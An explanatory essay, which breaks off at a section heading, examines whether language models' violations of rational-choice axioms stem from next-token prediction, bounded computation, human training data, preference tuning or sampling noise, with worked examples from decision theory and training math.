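# Bounded rationality in language models: do their decision errors come from next-token prediction?

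## Rational choice and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, write code and give advice. When researchers offer such models gambles, ask them for estimates or have them play games, the answers often break the rules of rational choice, which economists and philosophers use to judge whether a set of decisions is consistent. People break these rules too. Herbert Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for choice under limited information, time and computation, and researchers now apply it to machines as well.

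Researchers disagree about where the models' errors come from. Puutio and Do argued in a 2025 preprint that the errors are similar across models and therefore emerge from next-token prediction, the first task language models are trained on. Other explanations attribute the errors to the human text in the training data, the network's architecture, later training, limited computation or random noise. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what counts as an error and how a model is trained.

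### Expected utility and its axioms

The usual standard is expected utility theory, the orthodox account of how one ought to choose under uncertainty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Take an option L, a "lottery", that leads to outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + …

where the utility function u gives each outcome a number for how much the chooser wants it. The rule is to pick the option with the highest total.

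We cannot observe a person's utilities directly, but we can infer them from choices between lotteries. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and that of Cardiff to 1, the utility of Bangkok must be 0.75.

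The justification for this rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They proved that a chooser's preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that the chooser can rank any two options, with ties allowed. Continuity requires that when B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Tests of language models mostly rely on the other two axioms, transitivity and independence.

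Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The standard argument for it is the money pump. Someone whose preferences run in a circle holds A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a little to swap C for A. Each trade looks fine to the trader, but he ends up with what he started with, less the payment, and the cycle can repeat. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) summarises work by Chadwick and colleagues, who found that intransitive preferences leave language models open to such trades.

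Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and otherwise C is at least as good as the same lottery with A in place of B, whatever C is. For example, a person who would rather visit Rome than Oslo should also prefer a coin flip between Rome and a day at the office to a coin flip between Oslo and a day at the office. The chance of a day at the office is the same in both, so it should not affect the choice.

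Framing invariance is not listed as a separate axiom because it is built into the theory. Preferences are defined over lotteries, not descriptions of them, so two wordings of the same lottery must receive the same rank. Time consistency is a further requirement: the ranking of two future outcomes should not reverse merely because they are closer in time. Someone violates it if they prefer 110 dollars in 53 weeks to 100 dollars in 52 weeks, but 52 weeks later choose the immediate 100 dollars without having learned anything new. Exponential discounting, which multiplies utility by the same factor δ for each week of delay, rules out this reversal. The initial choice is between δ⁵²·u(100) and δ⁵³·u(110), and 52 weeks later it is between u(100) and δ·u(110). Dividing both initial values by δ⁵² gives the later values, so the ranking stays the same.

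Framing is a well-known departure from rational choice in which a choice changes with the wording of the options. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. One group read that the certain programme would save 200 people, and the other read that 400 people would die. According to Simply Psychology's *Framing Effect*, 72% of the first group chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of the second.

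Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number. People first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres tend to guess a greater length than people first asked whether it is longer than 500, although neither number is evidence of the river's length.

Stated probabilities can also be tested for coherence. A forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Only one ticket will pay, so the forecaster spends $1.20 to get a dollar and loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities avoids every such sure loss exactly when it obeys the laws of probability.

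### The Allais problem

In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to the independence axiom, which uses two separate choices. In the first, A gives 1 million dollars for certain, while B gives an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, C gives an 11% chance of 1 million and D gives a 10% chance of 5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people choose A and then D, which violates the axiom. The structure is easier to see if each option is treated as a random draw from 100 numbered tickets.

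| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Within each choice the last column is the same for both options. Cover it, and A becomes C and B becomes D. In symbols, choosing A over B means

u(1m) > 0.89·u(1m) + 0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0)

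and taking 0.89·u(1m) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1m) > 0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0).

Choosing D over C means

0.10·u(5m) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1m) + 0.89·u(0)

and taking 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(5m) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1m).

This inequality is the reverse of the first, so no utility function can satisfy both. If u(0) is set to 0 and u(1m) to 1, the choice depends only on u(5m). The chooser should take A and C if u(5m) is below 1.1, and B and D if it is above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the same algebra with prizes of 100 and 500 million and reaches the same condition.

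Leonard Savage and Howard Raiffa held that choosing A with D is irrational and that people who notice the inconsistency should revise their choices. Lara Buchak accepts the pattern and replaces the theory with one that adds a term for attitude to risk. Others redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret, so "nothing" is a worse outcome under B than under D, and the contradiction disappears. Because unrestricted redescription could justify any choice, John Broome allows a distinction between two outcomes only where it would justify preferring one to the other. Regret also seems a strained justification for a language model's choices, unless we credit the model with something like disappointment.

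### Expected money is a different yardstick

The axioms do not require anyone to maximise expected money. In the Allais problem, A is worth 1 million on average and B 1.39 million, yet a person who chooses A (and then C) is consistent with the axioms. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for it may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. A utility function that flattens in this way produces risk aversion. If utility is the square root of the money, a sure 40 dollars has utility 6.3, while an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing has expected utility 5, although it pays 50 dollars on average. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people's subjective value flattens in this way for both gains and losses, so going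 from losing 100 dollars to losing 200 feels like a smaller change than losing the first 100.

Many tests of language models still use expected money as their yardstick. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, in which the rational choice is the gamble with the highest expected value, and acknowledges that equating utility with money is the simplest possible assumption. The assumption is convenient because it gives every question a right answer, but it means a model is marked wrong for taking the sure 40 dollars, even though some utility function fits that choice. Unless one option is plainly worse than the other, it takes at least two conflicting choices between gambles to show incoherence. The violation rate is the share of trials in which a pair of answers breaks a rule in this way.

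Andrews argues for testing coherence directly. Because the axioms are necessary and sufficient, a tester can check, without an answer key, whether the model's replies to a batch of invented choices fit some utility function. A model that passes cannot fail any further rationality test on the same data. Andrews cautions that a coherent model may still have terrible aims. He also suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions, because a language model can play many roles and it isn't clear that its answers as a cautious retiree should agree with its answers as a trader.

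### From text to a deployed model

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, is where next-token prediction comes in. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that might come next; training then compares this forecast with the token that actually came. The measure of failure is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy:

Loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

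The sum runs over the N tokens of the text, and p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the network assigned to the token at position t given the tokens before it. A token assigned 90% adds about 0.11 to the sum, one at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 1% adds 4.6, so the loss rises most when the network gave the actual token a very low probability. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how each weight in the network contributed to the loss and shifts it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula contains no payoffs and does not require the answer to one question to agree with the answer to another. The network is trained to predict both a forum post by someone who chose A and D and the textbook chapter that explains why that pair is inconsistent.

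What comes out is a base model. It holds no stock of ready-made replies. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes it as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, and he separates that distribution from any particular text that someone draws from it. The drawing is a step of its own. A program can always take the most probable token, or it can sample at random in proportion to the probabilities, perhaps after discarding the unlikely tail. A setting known as temperature sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. If zᵢ is the raw score that the network gives to token i, its probability at temperature T is

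pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A model that must answer with one of two letters might give the first a probability of 70% and the second 30% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 84 to 16, and at temperature 2 it becomes about 60 to 40. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the first letter approaches 100%.

Sampling alone can produce violations. If a model gives A a 70% probability in the first Allais choice and C a 70% probability in the second, it has the same preference in both. But if each answer is sampled separately at temperature 1, the two answers will be inconsistent in 42% of trials. The rate falls to 26% at temperature 0.5 and to zero at temperature 0. These inconsistencies are noise, so they split evenly between A with D and B with C. Systematic error would produce more of one kind than the other, so the overall violation rate isn't enough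 to detect it.

Most language models in use have gone through post-training, which usually starts with instruction tuning. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to lower its log loss on those responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the text is now a curated set of answers from an assistant. The model learns to answer a question, whereas a base model might continue with more questions.

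Preference tuning changes the objective itself. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Its predictions are used as a reward. The model is then trained to increase the average reward of its answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model before preference tuning. This trains the model to give answers that raters like, even if they aren't the most likely continuations of internet text. If raters prefer cautious financial advice, this stage can make the model more cautious about gambles.

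Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses a program instead of raters. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, writing out its working, and the program checks each final result. Training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable, but no one specifies what the working should look like. This stage is characteristic of reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, whereas a conversational model has had the instruction and preference stages and replies more or less at once.

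All of these stages adjust the same weights. Lin argues against the common view of post-training as a removable filter over a neutral core, citing the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 as one example. Its refusals on political subjects come partly from filters in the official app and partly from the weights. Outside groups trained the published weights further on factual answers to the suppressed questions. The resulting models had the same pretraining, but they refused less and kept their ability to reason.

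A deployed model has therefore been trained on several objectives, and log loss on a huge body of text is only the first. The model still produces its answers one token at a time, but how it writes is easily confused with what its training rewarded, and only the latter bears on where the errors come from. When a commercial chatbot picks A and then D, the habit may come from pretraining, the example answers, the raters or the reward for correct results. The company's hidden instructions or the temperature may also have contributed. Lin therefore wants evaluations to report the prompts, sampling settings and tools along with the model's name. The base model provides the best evidence about the next-token prediction claim, because it hasn't been trained on any later objective.

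## What bounded rationality means for a machine

The axioms of expected utility set the same standard regardless of how much work it takes to meet or how much time the chooser has. The chooser has to consider every option, assign a probability and a utility to each outcome, and keep all of its preferences consistent. Accounts of bounded rationality factor in this work in different ways. Under the loosest of them, almost any mistake by a language model would count as boundedly rational, since every computer is finite.

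### Searching until something is good enough

Simon set out the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared two years later, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper. Simon wanted to replace "economic man", who knows his options and can calculate which is best, with a decision-maker who has only the information and computing capacity of a real organism.

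This chooser looks at only some of the available options. He sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines the options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as an acceptable price. If the seller must answer each offer before seeing the next, this threshold may work well enough, even though an offer of 25,000 dollars is better than one of 16,000. Simon called the threshold an aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

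The reduction in search can be enormous. Simon estimated that eight further moves by each player from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for clearly won positions, and then for a move that led to one of them, he cut the number of lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. A player who searches this way finds a good move without learning whether it is the best.

In 1956 Simon asked how simple an organism's choice mechanisms could be while still producing the broad features of adaptive behaviour. He imagined an organism that needs only food, can see a short way ahead and wanders over ground with scattered food. It can survive by following a crude rule, as long as the food isn't too sparse and it can go long enough between meals. He called this satisficing. The organism would starve if it followed the same rule on barer ground, so judging the rule requires knowing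 the environment.

Simon wrote that the approximations organisms use "may not be the best", even at the level of complexity they can handle. He also thought that choosers don't weigh the cost of further search against its benefit, because they generally don't know that cost. In an appendix he worked out the ideal acceptance price for the house on each day and found that the seller would need almost complete information about future offers to calculate it. A real seller starts high and adjusts the price as the offers come in. Calling a language model boundedly rational in Simon's sense therefore describes how it falls short of the ideal, but leaves open whether it could have done better with the same resources.

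### The best program a machine can run

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian look for a standard of rationality that a real machine could meet. They start from the perfectly rational agent, which always takes the action that maximises expected utility given what it has perceived. In most interesting environments, no program can do this, because the next event arrives before the calculation ends. For example, a chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would run out of time before it found the best move.

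They therefore maximise over programs instead of actions:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments, each with its probability. V is the expected utility of the outcome when program l runs on M in those environments. A program in L_M that maximizes V is bounded-optimal. It need not represent the utility function, which is part of the designer's problem.

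Suppose one procedure finds an answer worth 0.2 in two seconds, another finds one worth 0.5 in five seconds, and a third finds one worth 0.7 in seven. With a fixed deadline of six seconds, the bounded-optimal program runs the five-second procedure. Russell and Subramanian prove that, in general, the bounded-optimal program runs the best procedure that finishes in time. An observer who knew only that an answer worth 0.7 existed would record an error on every trial, even though no change to the program could remove that error.

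Limited memory can change the equilibrium of a game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two players without computational limits know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. They defect in the last round because their choice can't affect any later round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. But if each player is a simple machine with a limited number of internal states, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. Abraham Neyman stated this theorem in 1985, and Russell and Subramanian treat it as a result about bounded optimality in which memory is the scarce resource. A tester who uses the unbounded equilibrium as the standard could mark down a program for cooperating when it is playing well for the machine it runs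 on.

For a language model, M is a network of a given size and a program is one setting of its weights. Whether the model is bounded-optimal depends on what V measures. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the log loss. If V is the negative of that loss, a well-trained base model may come close to the best predictor that its network can implement, although training does not guarantee it. If V is the utility of the model's own choices, pretraining did not select the weights to maximize V. The same network could then be nearly optimal at predicting text and poor at choosing between gambles.

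### Anchoring as an economy of effort

In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned the engineering standard into a method for studying people. They propose that a psychologist specify the task, the available mental operations, and the time and effort each operation takes, then derive the strategy that best balances the quality of the decision against the time and effort needed to reach it. If people's behaviour matches that strategy, including its errors, then the errors result from a sensible use of limited time and effort. If it doesn't, the psychologist revises the assumptions about the operations and what they require, and tries again.

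Anchoring is their best-known example. Suppose a person estimates the length of a river by starting from the number in the question and adjusting it step by step towards a plausible value. In a simplified version, the anchor is 100 units from the best estimate, each step halves the remaining distance, and the time for each step counts as 5 units of error. After three steps, the remaining error is 12.5 and the time counts as 15, for a total of 27.5. A fourth step lowers the total to 26.25, and a fifth raises it to about 28.1. To minimize the total, the person should stop after four steps, with the estimate still 6.25 units off in the direction of the anchor. If the time for each step counts as 20 units instead, the person should stop after two steps, with the estimate 25 units off.

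So the bias is systematic, and it is also what an efficient estimator would produce. If this explanation is right, people should adjust less when time is penalized more heavily and adjust more when errors are. They did both in experiments that Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues published in 2018. A list of anchored estimates would not have been enough to show that the bias responds to these penalties, since a habit that didn't weigh time against accuracy would produce the same list.

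### A price for leaving the default

Lieder and Griffiths need to know which mental steps a person takes, whereas Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, work at a more abstract level. In their model, a decision-maker starts with a default policy, the probabilities of choosing each option before any deliberation. Deliberation shifts the probabilities towards better options, and the larger the shift, the more information processing this requires.

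To measure the cost, Ortega and Braun assume that it depends only on the probability of the event that the decision-maker narrows down to, that it changes in one direction as that probability changes, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Because the probabilities of successive steps multiply while their costs add, the cost has to be a logarithm. With p₀ for the default policy and p for the final one, the decision-maker maximises

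F(p) = Σ p(x)·U(x) − β · Σ p(x)·log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from p₀; it is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number β is the price per unit of movement. (Ortega and Braun use β for the inverse of this quantity, so their large values are small ones here.)

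The solution takes a few lines. Define a candidate policy

p*(x) = p₀(x)·exp(U(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x)·exp(U(x)/β) over all options and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

U(x) = β·log[p*(x)/p₀(x)] + β·log Z

Putting this into F(p), the terms in p₀ cancel and leave

F(p) = β·log Z − β · Σ p(x)·log[p(x)/p*(x)]

Only the last sum depends on p, and it is the KL divergence between p and p*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. So the best policy is p*, which is each option's default probability multiplied by exp(utility/β) and then normalised.

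Suppose the default gives the worse of two options a probability of 0.8 and the better one 0.2, and their utilities are 0 and 1. When β is 1, the worse option keeps its weight of 0.8 and the better one has a weight of 0.2 × 2.72, or 0.54. After normalising, the better option has a probability of about 0.40. The decision-maker still picks the worse option most of the time, which is right at this β because moving entirely to the better option would incur a penalty of 1.61 for a gain of at most 0.8. When β is 0.25, the better option's weight is 0.2 × 54.6, or 10.9, and its probability rises to about 0.93. As β approaches zero, that probability approaches 1, and as β grows very large, it returns to the default of 0.2.

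Solving this equation before every choice would be harder than the problem the decision-maker was trying to avoid. In Ortega and Braun's account, he instead draws options at random until his resources run out and keeps the best one he has seen. An observer can then describe his choices with the formula. With the same default, this procedure finds the better option 36% of the time after two draws, 49% after three and 93% after twelve. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 therefore has about the same effect as going from two or three draws to twelve. Ortega and Braun prove a general correspondence of this kind, which connects their account to Simon's seller, who also looks at one offer after another and stops.

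The formula can produce both noise and systematic error. With equal defaults, the better option always gets more than half the probability and mistakes are random, but an unequal default biases mistakes towards the option the decision-maker already favoured.

The formula doesn't produce the Allais pattern so easily. A's advantage over B in expected utility equals C's advantage over D. If the default and β also stay the same, the formula gives A and C the same probability, so the inconsistent pair A and D should occur exactly as often as B and C. For A and D to occur more often, the default or β must change from one choice to the other. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that the Allais paradox is not straightforward to explain in their framework, and they suggest that β may change with the context or that the decision process may have a further bias. Without independent evidence about that change,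 one could easily fit the formula to almost any pattern of choices.

### Preference tuning has the same solution

The developers of language models arrived at the same equation from another direction, through the reward and the penalty in preference tuning. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the pretrained model. Replace utility with reward and the default policy with the base model, and it is F(p) again. The best tuned model gives each text x the probability

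π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the base model and r the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the short proof for models that act over a sequence of steps.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, in which the base model is the prior, the reward serves as evidence, and the tuned model is the updated belief. They explain that without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, and the model would lose the variety of its language.

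The formula implies that a commercial chatbot's errors can come from pretraining and remain after preference tuning. If a base model answers a pair of gambles inconsistently 80% of the time, and raters' reward for the consistent answer is higher by 1, the tuned model would still be inconsistent about 60% of the time with β at 1, and about 7% with β at 0.25. If the raters don't notice the inconsistency and reward both answers equally, the exponential factors cancel and the model stays inconsistent 80% of the time at any β.

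These figures describe the optimum, which actual training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary, and it doesn't explain, for instance, why other researchers found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

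The formulas match exactly, but β means something different in each setting. For Ortega and Braun, it is the penalty for processing information when making a decision. In preference tuning, developers choose it to stop the model from drifting too far from the original. A model tuned with a high β does as much computation per answer as one tuned with a low β, since both pass each token through a network of the same size. Sticking to a bad default therefore saves the tuned model no computation, and the shared formula is not evidence that it does.

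### What limits a language model's computation

The most important limit on a language model comes from its architecture, usually a transformer, which passes every token through a fixed number of layers. The amount of arithmetic per token grows with the length of the preceding text, because the network compares each token with earlier ones, but the number of sequential steps stays the same. The next token gets the same number of layers whether the question is 2 + 2 or a ten-stage investment problem. The network can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. A reasoning model must also answer within a token limit set by the developer or the user.

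In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal prove that constant-depth circuits can simulate any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and whose internal numbers have a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. These circuits have the same number of layers however long the input is, and they consist of simple gates, some of which check whether enough of their inputs are on. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves efficiently, because some problems seem to need a long chain of steps, each depending on the last. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can solve those problems for inputs of every length when it has to answer at once.

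Writing out the steps changes this, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the result of one pass through the layers is available to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer with a small adjustment to its design can do anything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024): with T written steps,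 a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can.

These theorems are about inputs that grow without limit and what some setting of the weights could compute. We can't use them to predict which weights training will find, but they help us separate the errors that fixed depth might explain from those it doesn't. Comparing two lotteries with a few outcomes each takes only a few multiplications and additions, and constant-depth circuits with counting gates can multiply and add numbers of any length. Fixed depth therefore doesn't force a model into the Allais pattern. It is a much more plausible explanation for failures in long games, where the value of a move depends on a chain of replies.

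A defender of the bounded reading can point to the weights instead of the layers. A network has a finite number of weights and uses the same ones for translation, programming, chemistry and everything else. Handling gambles with a rough rule might be a good use of that capacity, just as a person who rarely gambles has little reason to practise. This explanation is coherent in Russell and Subramanian's terms, since they judge a program by its average performance over a set of environments. To support it, someone would have to show that making better choices between gambles makes the network worse at other tasks.

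### Which errors qualify

Simon's loose sense of bounded rationality can't settle the dispute about next-token prediction, because it fits every proposed cause of the errors. Noise, bad data and poor tuning all produce a system with finite resources that falls short of the ideal. Bounded rationality explains an error, rather than just relabelling it, only if the error results from using scarce computation well. This requires that the limits on computation affect the task, and that avoiding the error would take more computation than the improvement is worth.

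An error that a model copies from people doesn't meet this condition. A person who gives an anchored estimate may be sensibly avoiding another minute of thought. Thousands of such estimates then enter the training data, and a model learns that high numbers in a question tend to precede high numbers in the answer. If the model could have produced the unanchored estimate with one pass through the same layers, the error saved no computation. It might still be a good prediction of what a person would write.

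Errors made when computation is plentiful don't count as bounded rationality either. If a reasoning model has room for thousands of tokens and needs only a few dozen to notice that two descriptions of a disease programme are equivalent, but still reverses its choice when the wording changes, a shortage of computation can't be the reason. The case is less clear when a tester demands a one-letter answer with no working, because the tester has then imposed the limit. Ku and colleagues report that models' choices between gambles were almost completely rational when the models wrote out their reasoning, but noisy and sometimes insensitive to the probabilities when they didn't. That pattern is consistent with a real shortage of computation.

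Perfect coherence is arguably the wrong standard for any finite mind. Checking whether statements about 40 independent facts are consistent would take about a trillion rows in a complete table of possibilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes epistemologists who conclude that complete consistency isn't an appropriate norm for human beliefs because a full check is impossible. Their argument is strong when applied to everything a language model might ever assert, but much weaker when applied to two lotteries that fit on half a page.

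Incoherent probabilities show how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, was asked for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the two answers systematically failed to add up to 100%. Its repeated answers to the same question also varied most for events near the middle of the scale and least near the ends. An estimator that recalls n examples and reports the proportion that fit would show the same pattern of variation, because the variance of that proportion is p(1 − p)/n, which peaks at p = 0.5. With ten examples, its answers would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points at 50% and 9 at 10%. Small samples require little computation, so GPT-4 could be using them to save effort. But human judgements show the same curve, and GPT-4 could have learned it from people's stated probabilities.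 A scale that stops at 0 and 100 also leaves less room for variation near its ends. Deciding between these explanations would require making it easier for the model to use more computation and seeing whether the incoherence shrinks.

Some researchers attribute models' reasoning errors to people. Karanjai, Alsagheer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Rationality Between Large Language Models and Humans*, gave ChatGPT standard reasoning tests. On the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone, ChatGPT scored 28% and a laboratory sample of people scored 33.7%. They warn that irrational human feedback produces irrational models. They didn't test this by varying the feedback, but if they are right, the errors come from people and have nothing to do with limited computation. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, goes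 further and claims that models retrieve the solutions to well-known games from their training text, which lets them bypass the limit that shapes human errors.

Calling a language model "boundedly rational" is defensible if a writer means the term as Simon did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that the term now covers a wide range of descriptive, normative and prescriptive accounts. But asking a model each question once, at one setting, measures only a violation rate, or at best a systematic error. It doesn't measure the resources the model would have needed to avoid the error, so calling the model "boundedly rational" on that evidence is a hypothesis about the cause.

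## The claim that next-token prediction causes the errors, and its rivals

Puutio and Do call language models boundedly rational and also name a cause. They collected 1,600 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a model they call GPT-Mini. They used Allais-type lotteries to test independence, choices between earlier and later rewards to test time consistency, and gain and loss wordings to test framing invariance. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they counted cooperation in the final round as a failure of sequential rationality, which requires each move to be the best one available when the player makes it.

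On average, the models violated independence in 36% of trials, time consistency in 34%, framing invariance in 33% and sequential rationality in 32%. Puutio and Do consider these rates close to those of people in laboratory experiments. Because the effects were consistent across architectures, they conclude that bounded rationality is "an emergent feature of next-token prediction objectives".

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

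1. The answers they counted as violations are errors.
2. The errors lean in one direction, so chance doesn't explain them.
3. The four models make the same errors at similar rates.
4. Next-token prediction is the only relevant thing the four models have in common.

If all four are true, next-token prediction is the likely cause. Each is open to doubt, and the claim about what the models have in common is the weakest.

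### Cooperation in the last round

Whether cooperating in the last round is an error depends on what the player values. In a common version of the game, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose a player values each of the other player's points at w times one of her own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5, so she should cooperate when w is above 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so she should cooperate when w is above 1/4. A player with w above 2/3 therefore maximises expected utility by cooperating in the last round, whatever she expects the other player to do.

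GPT-4o's cooperation seems to depend on the goal in the prompt. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) had five models play a game of exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round, while GPT-4o and the other three cooperated throughout. In an open-ended version of the game, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini almost always defected when an added instruction told them to maximise their own points. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* reports that some models were also generous in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. These models offered more than half.

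Concern for the other player doesn't explain every error, though. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) includes a control game called Prisoner's Delight, in which the same action is best for each player and for the pair. GPT-3.5 often failed to choose it. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), models cooperated more when told that the chance of another round was zero than when told that there would be a single round. Both prompts describe the same game, so a consistent altruist would play the same way in each.

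*In LLM reasoning, there is irrationality on top of value misalignment* draws the same distinction mathematically, between holding the wrong values and failing to maximise the values one has. Testers can't tell the two apart from a rate of last-round cooperation unless they have specified what the player should value.

### How much of the 36% could be noise

Imagine a chooser with consistent preferences who gives the wrong answer to any question with probability e, independently each time. Her two answers to the Allais problem conflict when she slips on exactly one of them. If she slips on both, she reverses both choices and the pair is consistent again. The probability of a violation is therefore

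e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

Setting this to 0.36 gives an e of about 0.235, so an unbiased chooser who slips on slightly less than a quarter of the questions would match the violation rate for independence. A language model would behave this way if it gave its preferred letter a probability of 76.5% and sampled at temperature 1. If the time and framing tests also compared pairs of answers, slip rates of about 22% and 21% would account for their violations. Last-round cooperation takes only one answer, so the slip rate there would have to be the full 32%. Tossing a coin for every answer would produce violations in half of all pairs.

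If a chooser prefers A and C, its slips would divide evenly, like the sampling noise described earlier, into 18% A with D and 18% B with C. A systematic error of the human kind would produce mostly A with D. Puutio and Do's abstract gives only the 36% total, which fits an even split and a split of 34 to 2 equally well.

Even an uneven split can come from slips alone, because one question may be harder than the other. With slip rates of 10% on the first question and 32.5% on the second, the total is still 36%, but about 29 points of it are A with D and only 7 are B with C. A change in the majority choice is stronger evidence, since a chooser with fixed preferences who slips less than half the time can't produce one. People do show such a change in a version of the Allais problem cited in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024), where 83% chose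 the riskier option at first, but only 18% did after the experimenters changed the outcome shared by both options.

Research on people also suggests testing basic consistency alongside the famous paradoxes, as a control. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility on the same subjects. For the vast majority, departures from independence were small compared with departures from more basic requirements, such as transitivity or preferring a better chance of a better prize. Someone that inconsistent will sometimes fail an Allais test without having any particular difficulty with independence. A tester who uses only the paradoxes can't distinguish general inconsistency from a specific problem with independence.

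Language models are often simply inconsistent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve reasoning problems from psychology, ten times each, and found that the same model often gave very different answers to the same problem. Most of the wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5, which Puutio and Do also tested, made a typical human mistake in 22% of its answers and was wrong in some other way in 44%.

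### Whether the models err alike

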